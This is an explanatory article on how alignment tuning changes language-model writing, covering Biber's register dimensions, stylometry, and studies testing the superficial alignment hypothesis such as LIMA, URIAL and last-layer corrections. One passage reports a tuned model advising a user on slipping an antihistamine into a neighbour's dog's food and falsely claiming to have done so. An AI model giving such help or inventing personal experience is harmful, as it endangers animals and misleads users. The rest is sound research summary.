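# How alignment fine-tuning changes the writing of language models, and what register analysis shows about its depth

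## Base models, chat models and what linguists mean by register

Alignment tuning is further training that turns a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers people. Companies do it with example answers, human judgments of quality and rules about safety. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all made this way, and many readers recognize their even-tempered, orderly prose and frequent use of qualifications and lists. Researchers disagree about how much the training changes besides style. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it mostly teaches the model a format and a style. Others find that it also changes what the model claims, recommends and refuses. Much of the evidence comes from corpus linguistics, in which researchers count features of language across large collections of text.

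Take the question "Is it safe to run every day?" A base model, trained only to predict text, might continue it as a running forum would. Here is an invented specimen:

> I think you're fine. I've run most days since college and my knees don't hurt. I know a guy who quit because he felt tired all the time, but he never slept. Just don't go hard every day, and if something hurts, stop for a bit. You'll figure it out.

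A chat model, made from that same base model by alignment tuning, might write something closer to this:

> Daily running is generally safe for healthy adults. However, gradual increases in distance and regular rest days can reduce the risk of overuse injuries in the knees and feet. It is important to listen to your body. People with heart conditions should consult a doctor before starting a new routine.

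In both answers, the runner gets a yes and a warning against overdoing it. The second answer drops the contractions and adds a "However", which are changes in wording. The mention of a doctor is a change in content, since a reader with a heart condition might act on it. The missing anecdote is harder to classify. "I've run most days since college" is a chatty touch, but it is also a factual claim that a program cannot truthfully make. A single pair of answers cannot show whether the training changed the wording, the content or both, if only because a base model's next attempt might be quite different (a list of further questions about running, for example).

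### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, they minimize the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the collection. To produce text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

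The result is a base model. Its training text included forum posts, statutes and novels, and it tends to continue each in its own style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave base and chat models the first 500 words of human texts. The base models continued the texts, but the chat models tended to treat them as tasks and would summarize them, rate them or answer questions in them, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue.

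Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective of pretraining but applies it to different text. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they would like the assistant to give, and train the model to predict those answers. Each example trains both content and wording, so an answer that recommends seeing a doctor in measured prose trains the model to give that advice and to write in that style.

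Preference training starts with annotators comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted rewards. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to the model they started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the basic data show only which answer was chosen, so a choice made for accuracy is recorded the same way as one made for politeness.

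In safety training, developers apply the methods above to requests for dangerous or abusive help and reward refusals, warnings or safer alternatives. Anthropic's variant, constitutional AI, replaces some of the human judgments with a model's judgments of how well answers follow written principles.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The program checks correctness, not tone, so any effect on the prose must be indirect.

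Companies combine and repeat these stages in different orders, so comparing a base model with its finished chat version measures the combined effect of all the stages. The comparison alone cannot show which stage caused a given change.

### Register, genre and style

Linguists use "register" to mean a variety of language tied to a situation of use, and the same person writes differently in different situations. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists purpose, audience, whether the language is spoken or written, and the conditions of production among the circumstances that define a register. Friends in conversation can point at things, interrupt each other and ask what was meant, and they have no time to revise, so pronouns, contractions and short clauses suit them. A journalist writing for strangers has to name people and places, and so uses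 many nouns. A factually correct text can still miss its register, and Nieth and colleagues point out that it may then strike readers as unnatural.

*Register, Genre, and Style*, a textbook by the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, separates three ways of looking at a text that everyday English groups together as "style". A register analysis looks for features that recur throughout a text and explains them by the situation in which the text is used. A genre analysis looks at the conventions that shape a complete text, which may appear only once, such as the salutation of a letter or the abstract of a research article. A style analysis also looks at recurrent features, but at ones that reflect the taste of an author or a period and that the situation does not require.

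The chat answer about running could illustrate register, genre and style. Its impersonal statements are a feature of register because they suit advice to a stranger. If it closed with an offer of further help, as many such answers do, that would be a genre convention. Frequent use of "It is important to" looks more like style, because nothing about running requires the phrase. Usage in the literature is looser. For instance, Biber and Finegan (1989), in *Drift and the Evolution of English Style*, applied "genre" to any variety that native speakers readily distinguish by its situation, which is close to what Biber and Conrad mean by register.

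### What there is to count

Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "but" and "she". They make up a large share of any English text but carry little information about its topic, so they are useful for measuring wording separately from subject. Hedges, such as "perhaps", "it seems" and "generally", weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim. Discourse markers, such as "however" and "in conclusion", link or organize stretches of text. Formatting covers headings, bullet points, bold type and numbered steps.

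These everyday categories do not exactly match the ones that corpus linguists count. Lancaster University's *Conversation and speech in American English*, a teaching unit built on Biber's method, gives word lists for each feature. Its "discourse markers" are the conversational words "well", "anyway", "anyways" and "anyhow". "However" and "in conclusion" belong to another category, conjuncts, which is typical of abstract and technical writing. The meaning of a finding that a chat model uses more discourse markers therefore depends on which list the researchers used.

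A cautious chat answer can be full of qualifications and still score low on hedges. The unit's "general hedges" are expressions such as "maybe", "sort of", "kind of" and "more or less", which are far more common in its American conversations than in its academic prose. "Seem" and "appear" form a separate category, which Biber tentatively associated with academic hedging. Neither list includes "perhaps" or "generally".

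Biber's scheme doesn't cover formatting, since he worked with running text, but formatting can still affect the counts. A bulleted list of noun phrases has few verbs or pronouns, so advice in bullets will tend to score as more "informational" than the same advice in sentences.

### Biber's multidimensional analysis

No single count identifies a register. Contractions are common in conversation but also in fictional dialogue, and a text may lack them because an editor took them out. In his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*, Biber therefore looked for groups of features that rise and fall together. *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, his later account of the method, traces the idea to a 1960 study by Carroll, who counted 39 variables in 150 passages of 300 words each and used an early computer to run a statistical factor analysis on the counts. Biber used 67 features and, as Biber and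 Finegan report, 481 spoken and written British texts from 23 genres.

The first step is counting. A program tags each word with its grammatical class, finds the features and converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts become comparable. (Average word length and vocabulary variety have scales of their own.)

Then comes standardizing. In Lancaster University's corpus, ordinary nouns occur about 210 times per 1,000 words and general hedges about 1.2 times. If one simply added such rates up, the nouns would drown everything else. The analyst therefore takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each feature in a reference corpus and replaces the rate F with

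z = (F − μ) / σ.

A value of +1.0 means one standard deviation above the reference average, whether the feature is common or rare. This gives every feature equal weight, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains.

The third step, factor analysis, finds the groups. It treats the many features as the visible effects of a few hidden variables, the factors, so that each standardized feature is approximately a weighted sum of them:

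z(feature) ≈ λ₁·factor₁ + λ₂·factor₂ + … + error.

The weights λ are the loadings. On Biber's first factor, private verbs (verbs of thought and feeling such as "think" and "know") have a loading of 0.96, contractions 0.90 and second-person pronouns 0.86, while nouns have a loading of −0.80 and prepositions −0.54. The opposite signs mean that texts rich in the first set of features tend to be poor in the second. Biber and Finegan disregarded loadings with an absolute value below 0.35. The same threshold appears in *Biber analyzer*, the guide to pybiber, a free software package for this kind of analysis.

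To place a text on the resulting scale, the analyst calculates a dimension score by adding the text's standardized values for features with positive loadings and subtracting those for features with negative loadings. Biber and Finegan use the loadings only to select the features, then count each one equally. Nieth and colleagues instead describe a sum that uses the published weights, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

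The last step is to interpret the factors, which statistics alone cannot do. Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve a common function, and then asked what that function might be. He and Finegan interpreted the first factor as reflecting both the speaker's purpose (to inform, or to interact and express feeling) and the conditions of production (with or without time to edit), hence the label "involved versus informational production". The label fits people well enough but needs some care with language models, because software does not run short of time to revise as a speaker does. A chat model's low score shows that its grammar resembles carefully edited informational prose, but is not evidence that the text was carefully edited.

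Biber's six dimensions of 1988, with some of the features behind each, are these:

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved production | Informational production | Private verbs, contractions, "I" and "you" |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns in "-tion" or "-ness" |
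| 4 | Overt persuasion | Little overt persuasion | "Should", "must", "will", conditionals, verbs such as "urge" |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information | Passives, conjuncts such as "however" |
| 6 | Elaboration under real-time conditions | Little such elaboration | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "these" before nouns |

Which end of a scale counts as positive is a convention that varies between papers. Biber and Finegan reversed the first dimension to suit their argument, and Milička and colleagues list situation-dependent reference as the positive pole of the third. The size of a unit also varies between dimensions. In Lancaster University's version, Dimension 1 sums 28 features and Dimension 6 only four, so a two-point gap is minor on Dimension 1 but large on Dimension 6.

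Most work on language models uses Biber's existing scales instead of running a new factor analysis. This makes results comparable, but it means measuring the output of 2020s software on dimensions drawn from older British texts. The dimensions also differ between languages. The Czech model that Milička and colleagues use alongside the English one has eight dimensions, derived from 137 features. The scales can still detect a shift within one kind of writing, which is what a comparison of base and chat models requires. Biber and Finegan applied three of the scales to four centuries of English fiction, essays and letters, and found that all three genres moved toward more involved, less elaborated and less abstract language.

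### Scoring the two answers

The two invented answers about running have 50 words each, so each occurrence of a feature counts as 20 per 1,000 words. Five features of Dimension 1 are enough to show the arithmetic. The means and standard deviations below come from Lancaster University, not Biber, and are based on 125 American texts (31 conversations, 14 speeches or meetings and 80 pieces of academic prose). This mix sets the zero point nearer to academic writing than a more balanced collection would.

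| Feature | Mean (SD) | Casual answer: rate | Casual answer: z | Assistant-style answer: rate | Assistant-style answer: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | 13.08 (8.50) | 60 | +5.52 | 0 | −1.54 |
| Contractions | 11.04 (15.72) | 100 | +5.66 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Second-person pronouns | 8.69 (12.54) | 40 | +2.50 | 20 | +0.90 |
| Prepositions | 95.02 (31.70) | 40 | −1.74 | 140 | +1.42 |
| Attributive adjectives | 49.05 (26.26) | 0 | −1.87 | 100 | +1.94 |

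The first three features have positive loadings and the last two negative, so the last two values are subtracted. The casual answer scores 5.52 + 5.66 + 2.50 + 1.74 + 1.87 = 17.29, since its last two values are negative and subtracting them raises the total. The assistant-style answer scores −1.54 − 0.70 + 0.90 − 1.42 − 1.94 = −4.70.

The scores fall in the expected order, but their sizes mean little. On the same five features, Lancaster University's conversations average about +7.0 and its academic prose about −2.1, so both invented answers are more extreme than the registers they imitate. This is because they are so short. One more "think" in a 50-word passage would add 2.35 points. According to Nieth and colleagues, the features become stable at around 400 tokens, so passages this short serve only as illustration.

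A dimension score can detect a change in how a text is written with some precision, yet miss a reversal of its meaning. Writing out the five contractions in the casual answer ("you are", "do not") lowers its score from 17.29 to about 10.1 without changing any of its claims. Changing "consult a doctor" to "avoid a doctor" in the other answer makes the advice dangerous but leaves the score at −4.70.

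### Stylometry

Stylometry also counts small words, but to try to work out who wrote a text. The classic case is the *Federalist* papers, the anonymous essays of 1787 and 1788 in favor of the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had a claim to the same twelve essays. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the rates of common words in the two men's known writings. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words and Madison hardly at all. They attributed the disputed papers to Madison on evidence of this kind.

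Function words suit the task because writers need them constantly, whatever the topic, and give them little thought. A common later method, John Burrows's Delta, standardizes the rates of the most frequent words much as Biber does, then averages the absolute differences between two texts. It uses no factor analysis, and the analyst need not know why a word such as "upon" separates the candidates. Detectors of machine-written text often work on this principle, and Milička and colleagues cite accuracies from 81 to 98 percent for detectors that use stylometric features.

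Stylometrists and register analysts can use the same measurements, such as pronoun counts, for different purposes. A stylometrist looks for habits that an author keeps across situations, and so treats register as a nuisance. Madison's letters, for example, might differ from his essays more than his essays differ from Hamilton's. A register analyst studies that difference between letters and essays, and treats personal habit as noise.

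In chat models, individual style is hard to separate from register. Milička and colleagues coin the word "aidiolect" for the habits of a particular model, by analogy with idiolect, one person's way of speaking. But a chat model mostly writes in one situation, answering a stranger's request, so some of what looks like its individual style may be the register of that situation. To distinguish them, researchers have to ask the model to write for other situations, such as a short story or a news report, and see which features remain.

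## The view that alignment mainly teaches a style

One way to find out how much alignment tuning teaches a model is to test how few examples it needs. If a base model already has an expert's knowledge and can write as a helpful expert would, among many other styles, then tuning only has to teach it which style to use, and a small number of examples should be enough. In 2023 a group of researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this idea with a thousand examples.

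### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is one part of the range of text that a base model can produce.

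The researchers gave LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums; 200 from the how-to site wikiHow; 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction; and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts widely but kept the answers in one style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they dropped every answer that used "I" or "my", mentioned another answer, or was very short or very long. In Biber's terms, they were selecting for register, since first-person pronouns are among the features that mark involved writing.

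Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with the leading chat models of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, Claude's in 46 percent and Google Bard's in 58 percent. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65 percent. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. In a test on a smaller model, using sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples barely changed the ratings, while filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

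Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a single question and answer. In ten live conversations, 15 of the model's 42 replies failed to do what the user wanted. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, only 1 of 46 replies failed. They argued that 30 dialogues could hardly teach a model to converse, so the model must have gained that ability in pretraining.

The percentages count ties, so they are less impressive than they sound. GPT-4's answer still won outright 57 percent of the time. A vote for an answer also doesn't show whether the voter preferred its facts or its layout. And the training examples taught more than style. Thirteen of them showed the assistant wholly or partly refusing a toxic or malicious request, and whether to help is a question of content. Thirteen were apparently too few, since LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with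 malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, the model recommended an antihistamine and claimed to have used it on dogs before.

The models LIMA was compared with are long obsolete, and so is its ranking among them, but its hypothesis has lasted. Researchers later tried to test it more directly.

### Ranking the chat model's words with the base model

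Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the base and chat versions of the same model one token at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. The chat model answers a question by greedy decoding, which means that it always writes its most probable next token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and everything the chat model has written so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
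3. The researchers sort the vocabulary by these probabilities and note the rank, η, of the token that the chat model chose.
4. If η = 1, the position is unshifted. If η is 2 or 3, it is marginal. If η > 3, it is shifted.

In the invented assistant-style answer about running, the chat model follows "Daily running is generally safe for healthy adults" with a sentence that starts with "However". A base model might rank "I", "But", "The" and "If" higher, which would give "However" a rank of 5 and make the position shifted. Later, given "People with heart conditions should consult a", the base model almost certainly ranks "doctor" first. That position counts as unshifted, although a base model writing on its own might never have mentioned heart conditions.

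Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 questions through Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted and 92.2 percent of the chosen tokens were among the base model's top three. They then looked at three pairs of models: Llama-2 with its official chat version, which had gone through RLHF; Llama-2 with Vicuna, a chat model made from it by supervised fine-tuning alone; and Mistral 7B with its fine-tuned version, Mistral-Instruct. They put the shifted share at 5 to 7 percent in all three (the paper's conclusion says 5 to 8, which fits the Llama-2 average better). Much the same tokens shifted in each pair:

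| Job in the answer | Tokens that often shift |
|---|---|
| Greeting the user or acknowledging the question | "Hello", "Thank", "Great", "glad" |
| Starting a list or an explanation | "Here", "To", "including", "1" |
| Warning, correcting or refusing | "However", "Instead", "sorry", "cannot" |
| Closing with a reminder | "Rem" (the start of "Remember") |

Most of the words that stated facts did not shift. In one answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length were also the base model's first choices.

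The base and aligned models disagreed mostly at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues tracked the rank and probability that the base model gave the chosen token, along with the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far apart they are. By all three measures, the models agreed more as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token the average rank dropped below 5, and near the end the base model's probability for the chosen token could come close to 1. Once the opening words have made it clear that this is an assistant's answer, the base model seems able to continue in the same way.

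This is good evidence that the tuning did not teach Llama-2 about Chihuahuas. It is weaker evidence that the tuning changed only style, because Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers and refusals as stylistic. "Cannot" is a common word that carries little information about the topic, but at the start of an answer it may determine whether the user gets any help.

The models in these comparisons were small and had not been trained with RLVR, which has since become an important stage of training. *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), examined models trained on mathematics with RLVR and compared whole probability distributions instead of ranks. The base and trained models made nearly identical predictions at more than 83 percent of positions with one RLVR method, and at more than 98 percent with a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions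 far more. Even where the predictions clearly differed, the RLVR-trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80 percent of the time. The few changed tokens still accounted for the gains in accuracy, so a change that affects few tokens is not necessarily stylistic.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' three categories to reasoning and mathematics tasks. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, again moved the model much less than supervised fine-tuning, and a substantial part of the shift from supervised fine-tuning seemed to concern what to say and how to present it. The finding that training leaves most token choices unchanged has therefore held up well for newer methods, but whether the remaining choices are stylistic depends on the training.

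### Prompting in place of training

If an assistant-like opening is enough to make a base model continue like an assistant, a prompt might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and relies on in-context learning, a language model's tendency to continue patterns in its prompt.

The URIAL prompt is about 1,000 tokens long. It describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and then gives three sample exchanges. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests going to the authorities. The other two are about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and about common types of renewable energy. Both answers open with a greeting and then list numbered points, each with a topic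 and some details. The user's actual question follows these examples.

To score the results, the researchers put together 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were these:

| Base model | Simple prompt, no examples | URIAL | Official chat version |
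|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On the two stronger base models, three examples in the prompt scored higher than the companies' own tuning. The style of the examples seems to have mattered a good deal. Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with plain, terse example answers and 4.33 with URIAL's. Some of that difference comes from safety, where URIAL's sample refusal must have helped, but helpfulness also rose, from 3.32 to 4.22.

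One example from Lin and colleagues fits the style view less well. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while Mistral-Instruct answered that it had not changed. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model forget things. If so, tuning can unintentionally change the content of a model's answers.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. Some of the results:

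| Model | URIAL: question | URIAL: follow-up | Chat version: question | Chat version: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher only on the first question, and only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored clearly lower with newer models, and on follow-up questions it scored lower with every model. The prompt contains no follow-up questions, which partly explains the follow-up results. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the model's chat version scored 7.73.

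Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples contributed less than they first appeared to. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated tokens. With the same settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first question, against 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for URIAL but arguably supports the hypothesis behind it, since the base model could follow instructions reasonably well without examples.

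Another experiment altered the examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with the normal prompt and 6.83 with the questions deleted, so it apparently picked up most of what it needed from the look of the answers. But when each answer was attached to the wrong question, the score fell to 5.69, and in a longer prompt with six examples it fell from 7.81 to 2.13. The mismatched answers were still in the right style, so the model was picking up more than style from the examples.

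Scores leveled off after 10 to 30 examples were added to the prompt. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the same examples worked about as well as prompting up to about 50 examples, and its results kept improving with more. Fine-tuning also improved answers to follow-up questions, even though the training data contained none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can infer the style of a response from examples in its prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much else. If they are right, prompting can teach the style part of alignment, but fine-tuning teaches something more.

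Even a few words can give a base model one typical trait of chat models, their predictability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this trait with the branching factor,

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's output and N is its length in tokens. If B = 6, the next token is on average as uncertain as the roll of a fair die. Alignment tuning typically divided B by two to five, and at the start of an answer it could cut it from 12 to 1.2.

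They then let the base model Llama-3-70B write answers. Whenever it gave no next token a high probability, a much smaller chat model supplied a single word. These interventions came mostly near the beginning of an answer, and the large model's branching factor dropped as it does after tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning steers a model toward stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model already had. The experiment supports this explanation of predictability, but it doesn't show whether the base model gives the same advice as a chat model would, because two equally predictable models can give different answers.

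Part of the reason that Lin and colleagues' shifts between the base and tuned models fade over an answer may be that text becomes easier to predict as it gets longer, with or without tuning. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then came down again in both base and chat models.

### Retraining only the last step

A language model predicts each token in two stages. A stack of layers first relates the words in the text so far to one another and condenses the text into a list of numbers, h. A final matrix, W, then just converts h into W·h, a list of scores for every token in the vocabulary, used to choose the next token.

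Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this division to measure how much of alignment is shallow. They froze the layers of a base model and trained only a correction, ΔW, so that its scores became (W + ΔW)·h. The target was the chat model's own predictions. At each position they minimized the KL divergence

Σ P_chat · log(P_chat / P_corrected),

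where the sum runs over the vocabulary. They call whatever the correction can learn "superficial knowledge". The results for two sizes of Llama-2 were these:

| Test | 7B: base | 7B: corrected | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: corrected | 13B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
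| GSM8K, correct answers | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On toxicity and safety, the corrected model matched the chat model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it closed only 53 percent of the gap at 7B and 62 percent at 13B. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, it closed nearly all of the gap at 7B but two-thirds at 13B. Mistral and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

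The likely reason is that a refusal is usually clear within about the first ten tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly those tokens, and that the correction removed nearly all of the difference there. The frozen layers presumably already encode that a request is about violence, so the correction only has to connect that to a phrase like "I cannot".

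Arithmetic has no such shortcut. In one problem about a bakery order, the corrected model laid out its work step by step, like the chat model, and got the three subtotals right: $204, $160 and $330. But it added them up to $894 instead of $694. In another, about a man who runs three sprints three times a week, it counted three sprints in total instead of nine. The orderly layout probably helps, which would explain some of the gain on GSM8K. But the model combines information from different places earlier in the text in its layers, which had not changed.

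The perfect safety scores may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of request, because Chen and colleagues trained the correction on questions from the same four collections that they used for testing, though not on the same questions. However, a variant of the correction learned from the 7B pair did carry over to another model, reducing the 13B base model's harmful answers to zero.

After training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 84 percent of the AdvBench requests, compared with 66 percent for the base model. With the URIAL prompt, the base model gave harmful answers to 7 percent.

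Zhou and colleagues used "superficial" to describe changes in format and style, whereas Chen and colleagues use it for changes located at the last step in the network before a token comes out. Even a small change at that step can alter content, as when a model that used to explain how to commit a crime now declines. Chen and colleagues' safety results are evidence that alignment can be shallow in the network, which is compatible with large changes in content.

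### What "superficial" can mean

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to clear up this confusion. They distinguish three arguments that people have made for the hypothesis: that a base model needs few examples, that only a few of its parameters have to change, and that a prompt will do without any training. To compare them, they convert all three into the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T for someone who already has a model with parameters θ is

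C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ },

the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on the task with the help of the model. The model itself does not count toward the length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper bound.

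Each argument suggests a way of writing such a program:

| Sense of "superficial" | What the program contains | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by prompting | A compressed prompt | Shortest programs, with modest gains |
| Few examples | Compressed training examples and code to train on them | Medium-length programs |
| Few changed parameters | A small set of new parameters | Longest programs |

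Some of the programs were tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. The unadapted base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller Olmo model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

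Getting the best possible score took much more. With the 7B Olmo model it took about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as writing only in lowercase. Rules about format, which ought to be the easy part if alignment is mostly style, needed five times as many bits as the mathematics. (With SmolLM3, a smaller model, the mathematics needed far more.)

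Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of the same models. On these, a program of about 10,000 bits did nearly as well as any longer one. In their view, pretraining makes high scores possible, and post-training lets a short program achieve them. Part of the effect may come simply from the post-training data, which included training material for both tests.

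This framework also offers a reply to some earlier objections. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued against the hypothesis because reasoning continues to improve with more tuning data, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that reasoning is less superficial than the style findings imply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that whether an ability counts as superficial depends on the target score δ, since a program of a few hundred bytes may be enough for a good score but an excellent score may need a vastly longer one. Against Chen and colleagues, they found that retraining the last step of a model gives neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason why only that step should count as superficial. A short prompt can bring out an ability that a correction to the last matrix cannot. However,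 the two papers used models of different generations, and the newer base models may simply be better at mathematics.

The 2026 version of the hypothesis is much more precise than the one in *LIMA*, but it is no longer about format or style. It is about how much information a base model needs, and a small amount of information can change either wording or content. For example, the instruction "Tell anyone who asks about exercise to see a doctor first" would take up at most a few hundred bits, but it would change the content of the model's advice.

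## The view that tuning narrows many registers to one

Corpus linguists find that alignment tuning changes the grammar of a model's sentences, not just its greetings, list markers and warnings. By their counts, chat models build sentences differently from both people and base models, in stories and blog posts as well as in answers to questions. Some also argue that tuning weakens a model's ability to vary its grammar with the situation, so that a film script and a research article sound more alike.

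A shift in grammar and a narrowing of registers are separate claims. A model that added two abstract nouns to every paragraph would write everything a little more formally, but its scripts and articles would differ as much as before. To show narrowing, researchers have to find that registers have become more similar to each other, or that the texts within a register have become more alike. The evidence for a shift in grammar is much stronger than the evidence for narrowing.

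### Continuing human texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University used matched continuations, in which a model continues the first part of a human text and the researchers compare its output with the real second part. They collected 12,000 English texts, 2,000 each from academic articles, news, older fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave roughly the first 500 words of each text to six models and had them write the next 500. Four were the base and chat versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only as chat models. A program then counted 66 Biber features in every continuation.

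Here are some of the average rates, with each model's rate given as a percentage of the human one:

| Feature | Example | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B chat | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Stuffing his mouth, Joe ran" | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nominalizations | "development" | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Phrasal coordination | "nouns and verbs" | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
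| Agentless passives | "the model was fitted" | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |
| Contractions | "can't" | 18.1 | 129% | 139% | 60% |
| First-person pronouns | "I", "our" | 35.3 | 127% | 108% | 62% |
| "Because" | | 1.5 | 105% | 38% | 20% |

One of GPT-4o's sentences has two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The human writers used about one such clause per 500 words, while Llama's chat version used about two and GPT-4o used four or five. The human writers also used about 7 nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) per 500 words, compared with 11 for Llama's chat version and 16 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used about two agentless passives per 500 words, while the human writers and Llama's chat version both used about four.

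Only the Llama columns provide much evidence about tuning. The two Llama versions share their pretraining, so the jump in participial clauses must come from the tuning or from the prompt. The base models received only the text, while the chat models were also told to continue in the same style, tone and diction for exactly 500 words. GPT-4o has no public base version for comparison, so its low use of passives may come from tuning or from the text OpenAI trained it on.

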